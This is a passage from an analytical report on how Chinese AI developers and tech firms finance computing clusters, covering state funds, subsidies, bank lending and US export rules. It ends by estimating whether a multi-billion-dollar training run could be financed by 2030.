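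In 2026, however, the state became more involved in funding the developers. Investment funds linked to the Beijing and Shanghai governments bought shares in Moonshot, as did China Mobile, according to China Daily. The newspaper also reported in May that the national chip fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, but the only known state money in that round was the AI fund's 1 billion yuan. The second round brought in much more state money, so Rhodium's finding about private money fits the period up to the summer better than the autumn.

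The government is also a customer. In the first half of 2024, government bodies and state-owned companies issued tenders worth more than 1.3 billion yuan ($194 million) for projects involving large models, over twice the amount for all of 2023, according to Boullenois and colleagues. New procurement rules from January 2026 favour domestic products. These contracts help developers show revenue, but they would not pay for much computing once divided among many suppliers. State-owned companies are also reluctant to pay high prices for software.

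### Vouchers, cheap power, land and tax relief

Local governments support AI companies in ways that rarely appear in national totals. They control many grants and tax incentives, and China is unwilling to share the details, according to Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* (2025). Cheap land and other discounted inputs are the hardest to measure because there is so little data.

Some cities issue computing vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for rented computing. They suit small companies. A 30% voucher would save a start-up $300,000 on a $1 million bill. Renting the $12 billion cluster for four months could cost $2 billion, and the same discount would cost the city $600 million, or 4 billion yuan. Shenzhen, one of China's richest cities, set up a fund of 10 billion yuan for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News. Vouchers for a single tenant could use up 40% of a fund that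 size.

A large cluster benefits more from cheap electricity. According to *千亿All in，AI回报却为零* (山自, 2026), DeepSeek plans a data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips, where it will train a frontier model from scratch on domestic chips for the first time. If these chips draw as much power as those in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which uses 559 kilowatts for 384 chips, the computers will need about 233 megawatts. Adding 20% for cooling brings the total to 280 megawatts, or 2.45 million megawatt-hours a year at full load.

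The table shows how much a subsidised electricity price of $56 per megawatt-hour, the low price reported for some Chinese regions in 2025, would save against two possible market prices. For comparison, if the chips cost $20,000 each and the equipment around them costs as much again, the hardware costs $6.4 billion and loses $1.6 billion of value a year over four years.

| Price without subsidy | Yearly bill without subsidy | Yearly bill at $56 | Yearly saving | Saving as a share of the hardware's yearly loss of value |
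|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $195m | $135m | $60m | 4% |
| $112 | $275m | $135m | $140m | 9% |

In the more generous case, where the subsidy halves the price of power, it saves about $46 million on a four-month training run using the whole cluster. The run uses up about $530 million of hardware, so the subsidy helps but makes little difference to whether DeepSeek can afford the run. It also arrives month by month, after DeepSeek has paid for the chips. Even over four years, the saving is less than a tenth of the hardware's purchase price, and it does not fully offset the cost of the extra power that Huawei's chips need.

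The local government, the power companies or other electricity users have to pay for the subsidy. Saving DeepSeek $140 million a year costs them about 940 million yuan, and poorer provinces with cheap power would find it hard to offer this to many data centres.

Cheap land lowers the price of a data centre, but land and buildings are the smaller part of an AI cluster's cost. Relief from profit tax helps profitable companies most, so Tencent could gain a lot from it, while Zhipu and MiniMax, which lose money, gain little at present. Tencent is also among the 25 listed Chinese companies that received the most in direct government grants in 2024, according to Boullenois and colleagues. Much of this support therefore goes to companies that could pay for their own machines.

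Beijing has begun to restrict local support. Its 2025 budget report proposed standardising tax incentives, listing forbidden local subsidies, and requiring local governments to review or abolish programmes that conflict with national priorities. AI is a national priority, so data centres may keep their discounts even if other industries lose theirs. But average grants to listed companies fell in 2024 for the first time since at least 2016, which suggests that funding was already shrinking.

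### Cheap loans from state banks

The central bank can steer lending through relending, which means lending commercial banks low-cost money on condition that they lend to chosen kinds of company. The quota for its science and technology relending programme rose from 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) in April 2022 to 1.2 trillion yuan ($179 billion), about 8% of new corporate lending, by January 2026, according to Boullenois and colleagues.

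The programme covers far more than AI, and much of it supports smaller companies and factory upgrades. Chinese banks had 3.27 trillion yuan ($488 billion) of loans to small and medium-sized technology companies at the end of 2024, according to China Banking News. Lending on this scale is therefore normal for them, but a loan of several billion dollars to one AI developer would be a different kind of risk.

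Relending lowers the cost of a loan, but the bank still loses money if the borrower can't repay. Relending therefore encourages banks to lend more to borrowers they already trust, such as China Mobile or Alibaba, and does much less for Moonshot. The interest saving is also small compared with the value that chips lose each year.

Since March 2025 regulators have also let more bank-owned investment companies buy shares in businesses directly. This suits developers better than loans, because shares don't require fixed repayments unless the deal includes a redemption clause. It is riskier for the banks, whose finances have weakened. Their asset growth slowed from an average of 18% a year between 2007 and 2016 to around 9% between 2017 and 2024, and the major banks received 520 billion yuan ($78 billion) of new capital in 2025.

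### The national computing network

The largest sum discussed as state support is $295 billion (about 2 trillion yuan) for a national network of AI data centres, which is part of a wider infrastructure programme called the "six networks". The plan was still a draft in June 2026, according to James (2026), *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. At least 80% of the chips would be Chinese, and James doubts that domestic factories can make enough of them by the projected date of 2028.

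If the full $295 billion were spent between mid-2026 and the end of 2028, it would average almost 800 billion yuan ($118 billion) a year, compared with the 932 billion yuan that Rhodium expects all the companies it covers to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Either the total includes a lot of spending that telecom operators and cloud companies had already planned, or construction will continue well past 2028. The total is also one and a half times the 1.3 trillion yuan ($194 billion) that China budgeted for all science and technology in 2026, so it is unlikely to be all new public money.

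The number of chips required supports the same conclusion. If half the money went on AI chips and 80% of that on Chinese ones, the network would spend about $118 billion on Chinese chips. Huawei's new chip is estimated to cost $40,000 per H100-equivalent, so that would buy almost 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's output may grow, and other Chinese companies make AI chips too, but the network would compete for chips with every developer that wants its own cluster.

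The planning commission (NDRC) has so far been fairly cautious about data centres. According to Wang, it has told local governments to avoid duplicating one another's projects and has made approval for new data centres harder to get. However, a 2024 policy document lists very large AI computing centres among the technologies the government wants to commercialise. A national plan to build at a few sites would fit both policies, but giving every province a share would repeat the duplication the NDRC is trying to prevent.

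A network of data centres can send a customer's work to whichever site has room, which is useful for serving models and small training jobs. But in a very large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and long distances between them slow the work down. Half a million chips at fifty sites would therefore be much less useful for one large run than the same number at two or three.

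### Scattered projects and idle halls

China has tried before to plan where its data centres are built. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme aimed to move heavy computing to western provinces with cheap power. In 2023 and 2024, however, developers and local governments proposed more than 500 data-centre projects, many of them outside the west. Many of the data centres built in this boom have been idle or barely used.

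Low use makes computing expensive even when the building and power are cheap. A $1 billion data centre whose equipment lasts four years loses $250 million of value a year whether or not anyone uses it. At 25% of capacity, each hour of useful computing bears four times as much of that loss as at full capacity, and electricity discounts are unlikely to be large enough to offset the difference.

The waste is partly due to who makes the decisions. Private venture capital firms cluster in the rich coastal cities, while government funds are spread across the country, including its poorer regions, according to Stanford SCCEI. This helps regional development. Companies that received government money had produced less software than those private investors chose, but they grew faster afterwards, so officials may have chosen some of them well.

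Wang's argument that wasteful competition can benefit the country applies better to models and applications than to data centres. A failed developer's researchers can join a rival, but its chips may be too old, too few or in the wrong province to add to anyone's training cluster.

Boullenois and colleagues find that government guidance-fund money is increasingly concentrated in national funds and a smaller number of wealthy provinces. If that continues, the state will be better able to pay for large individual projects than it was during the boom of 2023 and 2024.

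### Could the state pay for a frontier cluster?

A cluster large enough for a four-month training run costing $1 billion would cost $12 billion, or about 80 billion yuan. One large enough for a $5 billion run would cost $60 billion, or about 400 billion yuan. The table compares these prices with existing sources of state money.

| Source | Size in yuan | Share needed for a $12bn cluster | Share needed for a $60bn cluster |
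|---|---|---|---|
| National AI industry fund | 60bn | 134% | 670% |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 100bn | 80% | 402% |
| Consumer trade-in subsidies, 2026 | 250bn | 32% | 161% |
| National chip fund, phase III | 344bn | 23% | 117% |
| Technology relending quota | 1,200bn | 7% | 34% |
| National science and technology budget, 2026 | 1,300bn | 6% | 31% |

China could clearly afford the smaller cluster. The money it set aside in 2026 to help people replace old cars and household appliances would pay for three of them. The larger cluster would cost more than China's biggest chip fund to date, and the chips would need replacing after four or five years.

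These comparisons use the price of Nvidia hardware. Matching the smaller cluster with Huawei chips would cost an estimated $21 billion to $30 billion, or 41% to 58% of the chip fund's third phase.

The AI fund is too small to buy either cluster, and the chip fund exists to strengthen manufacturers. The government could more easily ask state banks to lend to a state telecom operator, which would build the cluster and rent it to a developer. The operators have experience running large data centres, and banks consider them safe borrowers. China Mobile and China Telecom also own shares in DeepSeek, so they have an interest in its success. The government would spend little from its own budget at first, though it might have to cover losses on the loan later.

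Strained public finances make such a decision harder. Government revenue fell to 15.4% of GDP in 2025, less than half the average for rich countries, and the International Monetary Fund put the deficit at 14.3% of GDP, including borrowing outside the official budget. Local governments are poorly placed to help because the property market has slowed, and land sales were one of their main sources of money for guidance funds. Struggling industries also compete for support. Subsidies to makers of electric vehicles and batteries alone totaled $17.5 billion in 2024.

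Boullenois and colleagues think Beijing can keep funding industrial policy far beyond what most countries could afford for at least the next five years. They are more worried that it will spread the money too thinly, since it now wants to support almost every industry, from petrochemicals to quantum computing. A frontier cluster would require concentrated funding.

The preference for chips is less of an obstacle if the cluster uses Chinese ones. A large order from a state-backed developer gives Huawei and its suppliers revenue and a demanding customer, so the same money supports both the model and the chip industry. DeepSeek's plan for Ulanqab is an example. State investors have put about 29.5 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) into DeepSeek over its two rounds, roughly two thirds of the estimated cost of the hardware there at the prices assumed above.

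## Whether chips or money set today's level of spending

Chip supply to Chinese companies changed at least three times between early 2025 and November 2026. Spending should have risen and fallen with supply if chips were the limit, and barely changed if money was.

Chip prices complicate the comparison. When chips become more expensive, a company at its financial limit buys fewer of them for the same total. If its total spending rises instead, it had money to spare, even if it gets little more computing power.

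### Tencent in 2025

Tencent's capex averaged 23.3 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) a quarter in the first half of 2025 and fell to 13.0 billion ($1.9 billion) in the September quarter. Rhodium Group attributes the decline to difficulty obtaining AI chips while Washington gave conflicting signals about export controls. It thinks Alibaba was better placed because it had its own chips and more access to data centres abroad.

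Tencent sounded less worried at the time. According to iTiger's headline, it expected its 2025 capex to be below guidance and had enough GPUs in reserve. Tencent may have bought less because it needed less, which would fit Xiong's argument that Chinese companies were being prudent.

However, "sufficient" may have meant sufficient for Tencent's own products. A year later, after buying far more equipment, Tencent said its cloud revenue was growing faster partly because it had set aside more computing capacity for GPU rental and for serving models to customers. Some of those customers would probably have paid for the same services in 2025.

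A lack of money does not explain the decline well. Tencent made a profit of 64.9 billion yuan ($9.7 billion) in the September quarter of 2025, five times its capex, and had over 100 billion yuan more cash than debt. Alibaba had negative free cash flow that quarter but spent 31.5 billion yuan ($4.7 billion) on capex, more than twice as much as Tencent. It also spent 30 to 35 billion yuan on the food-delivery price war, according to 王.

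Even Alibaba could not get all the equipment it wanted. On its November 2025 results call, executives said investment was not keeping up with demand and that AI computing would stay scarce for two to three years, according to the summary in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

### The rise in 2026

Supply improved in 2026 as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made more chips and Nvidia's H200 became easier to buy. Tencent's capex rose from 31.9 billion yuan ($4.8 billion) in the March quarter to 52.8 billion in the June quarter and 81.4 billion ($12.2 billion) in the September quarter (韦, 2026, *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*). Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent more in the first half of the year than people had expected in January, according to Rhodium.

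The H200 can explain only part of the increase, because the shipments Rhodium mentions began in August. Alibaba and Tencent's combined reported capex rose 9% from the June quarter to the September quarter, but the cash they paid fell 9%. Tencent pays its suppliers with a delay, so much of the money for late-summer deliveries would not appear in the cash figures until the December quarter. The increase before August must have come from other chips, including domestic ones, and from higher prices.

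According to 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴：第二季度营收2715.2亿元*, Alibaba attributed the 60% rise in its September-quarter capex to a faster expansion of computing and to the reasons it had given for the June quarter, such as higher component prices. It did not list better chip supply among its reasons.

The table shows how much more equipment each company would have bought in the September quarter if the price of everything it bought had risen 46%, as the price of China's chip imports did earlier in the year.

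| | Capex, September quarter 2025 | Capex, September quarter 2026 | Rise in spending | Rise in equipment bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 13.0bn yuan | 81.4bn yuan | 527% | about 330% |
| Alibaba | 31.5bn yuan | 50.5bn yuan | 60% | about 10% |

Higher prices could account for most of Alibaba's increase but only a small part of Tencent's. Customers' growing interest in AI affected both companies, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them. The chip shortage seems to have hurt Tencent more in 2025, and Tencent's spending then rose much faster than Alibaba's, as expected if a lack of chips had been limiting it. But Tencent had also launched WorkBuddy, which uses a lot of computing power, so some of the increase may reflect a later decision to compete harder in AI.

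Tencent and Alibaba apparently bought at least as many machines at the higher prices as they had before, and when their cash flow didn't cover the cost, Tencent borrowed and Alibaba sold shares. If money had been the limit, they would have bought fewer machines when prices rose.

Alibaba's cuts to food delivery suggest that money did matter to it. It reduced its quarterly spending on competing in that market to about 10 billion yuan, saving 20 to 25 billion, while its capex rose by 19 billion. Without those cuts, its free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) would have been well over 50 billion. Alibaba might still have bought the equipment, but it would have had to use more of its savings or raise more from investors.

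### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department published the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, two days before Tencent announced its results and three days before Alibaba did. Exporters now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Large data centres also need one to supply substantial computing power to Chinese customers. ifeng reported that those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until about mid-February 2027.

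The export licences could stop a Chinese company from equipping a data centre it builds abroad, such as ByteDance's $25 billion project in Thailand. The restriction on renting has a less predictable effect on capex, because capex doesn't include ordinary rent. A company that loses rented Nvidia chips may buy domestic ones instead, which would raise its capex while its total computing power fell.

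Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told analysts that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 and reduce its capital expenditure to some extent, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He said this was based on a preliminary assessment, and that Alibaba would invest more actively in domestic computing and its supply chain. He was also still working out how the computing export rule would affect the overseas cloud business, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正在评估算力出口规则对海外云业务的影响* (2026).

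Wu expects cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the financial year starting in April 2027. 王 describes this as a cut from 50%, and Caixin also calls it a reduction. Yicai Global reports that the target "remains" 30% to 45%, but this is probably a mistake, since the first analyst to speak asked whether Wu was still confident of more than 50%. Wu expects growth to return to 50% or more in 2028, as domestic chip production increases. He kept the target of $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030.

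The possible cut seems to concern the long-term plan more than the next two years. 钛媒体 and ifeng report that Wu expects Alibaba to invest most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Their accounts agree with 饶's, so Yicai Global's report that Alibaba was already moving past its peak is probably wrong.

Tencent did not lower its spending plans and expects capex to stay near its peak through 2027. Its president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next version of Tencent's main model would take longer to train. He also said less advanced computing was available overseas, whether Tencent rented it or built it, according to Yicai Global. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, saw no effect on the cloud business because it mostly runs finished models, which need only a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips.

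Tencent's plans are consistent with the view that chips limit spending. If the rule mainly takes away rented foreign computing, Tencent can still buy as many domestic chips as its suppliers can deliver. The rule would then delay a model rather than reduce capex.

### Did Alibaba have another reason to cut back?

Alibaba had financial reasons to slow down. In the September quarter, its operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) in cash, according to Eastmoney, less than a third of its capex. Its free cash outflow was 58% larger than a year earlier. The day after the results, its Hong Kong shares traded at about HK$82, 27% below the price of the August placement, so another share sale would have been expensive. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alibaba Q2 2027* (2026) reported that management promised disciplined spending and a return to positive free cash flow.

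A chief executive who has to disappoint investors would also rather blame an American rule than admit that the company is overspending, so Wu's explanation is weak evidence on its own.

The timing supports him, however. Alibaba set the 20-gigawatt target in September, when Chinese technology shares had been falling for weeks and the company already knew its cash flow was negative. It began to reconsider the target only after the rule came out. If money had been the main concern, Alibaba would more likely have set a lower target from the start.

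Alibaba also wasn't short of cash. It had 487.9 billion yuan ($73 billion) in cash and liquid investments at the end of September, enough to cover 14 quarters of outflows at that quarter's rate, though it also has debts to repay. Its cloud customers were paying more in advance, 陈 reports. This is better evidence of a computing shortage than executives' statements, because customers rarely do it when computing is easy to get.

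Mizuho, a Japanese securities firm, expects the rule to limit Alibaba's computing and slow its cloud growth, but sees this as a delay, according to ifeng. Mizuho raised its target price for Alibaba's American shares from $200 to $205 on the day of the results.

A fall in actual spending would be better evidence than guidance. If Alibaba's capex drops in 2027 while it has plenty of cash and its customers are still waiting for computing, a chip shortage will be the likely reason. A drop after T-Head, its chip subsidiary, has increased production would probably reflect a lack of money or weak demand.

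### How a shortage of chips becomes a shortage of money

A cloud company that can't get chips can't rent them out, so it earns less to spend on the next cluster. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services was 61.0 billion yuan in the September quarter, or 244 billion ($36 billion) at an annual rate. Growth of 50% would add 122 billion yuan of revenue a year, which is 12 to 49 billion yuan ($1.8 billion to $7.3 billion) more than the 73 to 110 billion that growth of 30% to 45% would add.

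At the business's current profit margin of 14.5%, the slowdown would reduce Alibaba's profit by 2 to 7 billion yuan in the first year, which is at most a seventh of one quarter's capex. But even if growth then returned to 50%, revenue in every later year would be 3% to 13% lower than without the slowdown, unless Alibaba grew faster than 50% to catch up.

Scarcity also helps companies that already own chips. Mizuho thinks the shortage could support Alibaba's cloud prices and profit margins, and most Chinese developers and cloud companies have raised their prices in 2026. A shortage can therefore shift income to companies that own computing power from those that rent it.

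Prepayments reduce cash much faster than lost sales do. Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) of net cash in June to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt in September, even though it took in 8.4 billion yuan more from selling investments than it spent on new ones. Without the 86 billion yuan of prepayments for computing that quarter, it would have had about 72 billion yuan of net cash in September, more than in June.

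Tencent's negative free cash flow is therefore poor evidence that money limits its spending. Companies often pay far in advance because they fear a supplier will otherwise sell to someone else, whereas a company short of money would try to pay later. The prepayments still use up cash, and those made in that quarter equal about 25% of what Tencent could borrow if lenders limited its net debt to one year's earnings.

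Tencent's accounts already show some strain. Its adjusted net profit fell 6% in the September quarter, after a year in which profit grew by more than 10% every quarter, according to 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

Huawei clusters are more expensive than Nvidia's. If domestic factories eventually make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, the chip shortage will end, but each training cluster will need roughly twice as much capital. Wright's forecast could then come true because of export controls.

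Money can also relieve a chip shortage, though slowly. ifeng reports that Alibaba's T-Head has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. 王 reports that T-Head plans to start mass-producing its next chip, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027, and that the V900 has three times the computing performance of the current M890. Yicai Global reported that T-Head's chips would be able to train very large models from early 2027, but Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that its existing chips already can. Either way, Alibaba's main problem until 2027 or 2028 will be making enough chips.

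### Which limit applies to whom

Chips currently limit spending at Alibaba and Tencent more than money does. The evidence is strongest for Tencent in 2025, when its spending fell although it had plenty of cash. The same is probably true of ByteDance, since its first budget for 2026 reportedly allowed for a large increase if it could get more advanced chips, and banks offered it more money than it had asked for. Baidu is closer to its financial limit, with quarterly capex about five times its profit.

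If chips became plentiful, money would soon constrain the two large companies. If Alibaba doubled its capex from the September quarter's level, its free cash outflow would grow from 34.5 billion to about 85 billion yuan a quarter, and its cash and liquid investments would last less than a year and a half. If Tencent doubled its capex payments and made no more prepayments, it would be short by about 48 billion yuan a quarter. Borrowing up to one year's earnings would cover that shortfall for about a year and eight months. Both estimates assume that the new machines earn nothing at first, which is reasonable for a training cluster but too pessimistic for machines that serve paying customers immediately.

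DeepSeek's position changed during 2026. Liang says it needs 200,000 Huawei chips for a frontier model. The chips and the equipment around them would cost about $8 billion, assuming $20,000 per chip and the same amount again for equipment. That is more than DeepSeek raised in June but about a third of what it has raised since the start of the year. It had received only 8% of the chips when Liang gave the estimate, so chips are now probably a tighter limit than money for DeepSeek too.

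Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have raised too little to buy a cluster for a four-month, $1 billion training run, even if chips were plentiful. The chip shortage also hurts them because they rent computing power, and the shortage lets providers charge more and demand payment in advance.

Money alone may not get independent developers the best domestic chips either. Wu said T-Head's flagship products would go first to Alibaba's own model development and to its closest partners, according to Yicai Global. Alibaba owns shares in some of these developers, and those it counts as close partners may get chips that a richer competitor can't buy.

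## Whether a multi-billion-dollar run could be financed by 2030

By published estimates, no training run had cost $1 billion by mid-2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run, using Epoch AI's model database. That record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese runs have cost far less. A Chinese run costing $2 billion or more by 2030 would be much larger than any before it, and would require someone to put a large part of the country's AI spending into one cluster.

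### What the largest runs have cost

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models, each among the top ten for training compute when it was released. They calculated the cost of each run as the depreciation of its hardware, at about 28% a year, plus electricity. The cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

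Recorded costs have since risen more slowly. The trend implies about $740 million by July 2026, whereas ten times GPT-4's cost is $400 million, which means growth by a factor of about 2.0 a year. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models after early 2025, so the record may be missing the most expensive run.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. This roughly matches its other estimates, that computing per run has grown fivefold a year and that a dollar buys 49% more computing each year. The table starts from $400 million in mid-2026 and applies each growth rate for four years. The cluster prices assume that hardware lasts four years.

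| Yearly growth | Largest run in mid-2030 | Cluster for a four-month run | Cluster for a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times (since GPT-4) | $6bn | $77bn | $34bn |
| 2.4 times (2016 to 2023) | $13bn | $159bn | $71bn |
| 3.5 times (Epoch AI's current figure) | $60bn | $720bn | $320bn |

The last row is hard to believe. A $720 billion cluster would take more than half of the $1.36 trillion that, according to Caixin, forecasters expect American hyperscalers to spend in 2027. Epoch AI also doubts that the leading developers can keep quadrupling their computing power each year. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production, and continuing to quadruple it would mean more than doubling capital expenditure every year. An American training run costing $6 billion to $13 billion in 2030 is a more reasonable guess.

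### What Chinese runs have cost

The best estimates of the training compute used for recent Chinese models are in Cunningham (2026), *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Cunningham multiplies a model's active parameters by the number of tokens it trained on, and then by six, the usual approximation for operations per parameter per token. He estimates about 10²⁵ operations for LongCat 2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, and about 2.4 × 10²⁵ for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so the K3 estimate assumes the same amount as for LongCat. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, some 20 times the estimate for K3.

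Cunningham gives no prices. One way to estimate them is to follow *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which converts operations into chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 and prices each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. It assumes that the chip achieves 15% to 35% of its peak speed in the main stage of training. Under these assumptions, K3 cost between $30 million and $135 million, and LongCat between $12 million and $56 million.

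The other method is to price the hardware. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could complete a run the size of K3's in about 49 days. At $20,000 per chip, plus another $20,000 per chip for the surrounding equipment, the cluster would cost $2 billion, and the run would use up $67 million of its value. The two methods agree quite well, given how little data each is based on.

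The cost of a Chinese developer's largest run would rise from $67 million to $2.2 billion by mid-2030 if it grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for the world's largest runs up to 2023. A multi-billion-dollar Chinese run would therefore need fast growth, but no faster than American developers have already managed.

### Money for experiments and users

The final training run takes only a small part of a developer's computing budget. Researchers first test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs for all the models the companies released.

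| | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | $480m |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | $32m |
| Zhipu, year to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | $27m |

These are shares of spending. The final run's share of computation is higher because experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs or after a failure. MiniMax's percentage is uncertain because about 40% of its final-run total comes from a rough estimate for one video model. Without that model, the share is about 12%.

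A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, since it can learn from what they publish or train on their models' answers. The higher share of computing that MiniMax devotes to final runs fits this, but Zhipu's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Cunningham, writing about Chinese developers using Huawei chips, also thinks the final run may take a fifth or less of a programme's computing.

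Developers also pay for computing to serve users. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, according to Epoch AI. If a Chinese developer divided its computing spending the same way, and spent 10% to 23% of the training and research portion on final runs, those runs would take 6% to 14% of the total. A $1 billion run would then imply total computing spending of $7 billion to $17 billion a year, and a $5 billion run would imply $37 billion to $86 billion. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At 6%, about $3 billion of that would go to final runs, spread over several models.

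Researchers are another large expense. Staff, including employee shares, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely. That proportion should fall as runs get bigger, because a run that costs 20 times as much doesn't need 20 times as many people. Data can be expensive too. In the unconfirmed transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting that Momentum Works translated, Liang Wenfeng says high-quality labelled data costs as much in China as in America, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data themselves. He also says more money would not speed this work up much.

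### The sum for one company

ByteDance was reportedly considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026. If it spent that much in a year, with half going to AI chips and servers and half of those going into one cluster, the cluster would cost $17.5 billion. If that cost is spread evenly over four years, a four-month training run would account for about $1.5 billion of it, and a nine-month run for about $3.3 billion.

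The first assumption is cautious because ByteDance originally allotted 53% of its 2026 budget to AI processors, not counting servers. The second is generous because ByteDance has many users to serve and some of its data centres are abroad.

The $1.5 billion run would take a high but feasible share of ByteDance's computing. Chips and servers bought for $35 billion lose almost $9 billion of value a year, and the run would equal 17% of that, compared with an estimated 6% to 14% for other developers. ByteDance also owns older machines and rents others, which would lower the share.

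If ByteDance spends only 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), the same shares would give a $7.5 billion cluster and a run of about $600 million. If it spends $100 billion in 2027, the same shares would give a $25 billion cluster and a run of $2.1 billion. On its most ambitious plan, ByteDance could therefore pay for a multi-billion-dollar run well before 2030.

### Four paths for national spending

Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI capital expenditure to reach $193 billion in 2027, after growth of 33% in 2025, 103% in 2026 and 39% in 2027. Because growth rates vary so much, a single forecast for 2030 would be of little use. The table shows what share of one year's national spending a single cluster would need on four growth paths, again assuming four-month runs and hardware that lasts four years.

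| Path after 2027 | Spending in 2030 | $1bn run ($12bn cluster) | $5bn run ($60bn cluster) | $10bn run ($120bn cluster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% a year | $99bn | 12% | 61% | 121% |
| Flat | $193bn | 6% | 31% | 62% |
| Grows 20% a year | $333bn | 4% | 18% | 36% |
| Grows 39% a year | $518bn | 2% | 12% | 23% |

China's existing sites give some idea of what share of spending one site could realistically take. Huawei's Horinger campus cost an estimated $6.4 billion, buildings included, which is about a twentieth of what Chinese companies are spending in 2026. ByteDance's hypothetical $17.5 billion cluster would take an eighth. The next table applies both shares to the four paths. Its last column gives the price of an American run on Nvidia hardware that would match the computing done by the larger Chinese run on Huawei hardware, based on the earlier estimate that $12 billion of Nvidia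 hardware matches $21 billion to $30 billion of Huawei's.

| Path after 2027 | Run if one cluster gets a twentieth | Run if one cluster gets an eighth | American run with the same computing as the larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% a year | $0.4bn | $1.0bn | $0.4bn to $0.6bn |
| Flat | $0.8bn | $2.0bn | $0.8bn to $1.1bn |
| Grows 20% a year | $1.4bn | $3.5bn | $1.4bn to $2.0bn |
| Grows 39% a year | $2.2bn | $5.4bn | $2.2bn to $3.1bn |

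If hardware stays as concentrated as it is today, only the fastest spending path would finance a multi-billion-dollar run. If one company concentrated its hardware as ByteDance does in the example, even flat spending would be just enough. Training for nine months would multiply each of these figures by 2.25, though American developers may also be training that long by then. Epoch AI finds that longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

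Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the owner of a very large cluster would have to commit the money by about 2028 for a run in 2030. Buying the hardware over two years would roughly halve its share of each year's spending, but the first chips would already be losing value before the last ones arrived.

None of the four paths is guaranteed, because AI revenue must eventually cover the cost of the equipment. The estimates here assume, as before, that equipment lasts five years and that AI businesses keep half their revenue after running costs. On the flat path, equipment bought from 2026 to 2030 would lose $182 billion of value in 2030, and Chinese companies would need about $364 billion of AI revenue that year to cover the loss. Rhodium currently puts revenue from Chinese models at $10.7 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by a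 factor of 2.4 each year until 2030, or 2.7 on the fastest path.

That starting figure is too low because it leaves out most computing rentals and the extra advertising that AI helps to sell. Growth this fast is also possible, as Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025. But if Chinese AI revenue only doubled every year, spending would probably follow the falling path, unless the older businesses or the state kept covering the losses.

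### How the runs would compare with American ones

The last column of the table probably overstates Huawei's performance, because it relies on the chips' advertised speed. On paper, Nvidia's GB300 is about five times as fast as an Ascend 950DT. Cunningham estimates that it does eight to ten times as much work in actual training, because communication delays and failures slow Huawei's clusters further. At half the GB300's price, the Ascend would deliver only a fifth to a quarter as much training per dollar. The $5.4 billion run on the fastest path would match an American run of $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion, and the $2.0 billion run on the flat path would match one of $400 million to $500 million.

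Cunningham's ratio comes from a model of the two systems, not a side-by-side test. Huawei's software may also improve a good deal as more developers train on it. But Nvidia's chips are improving too, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

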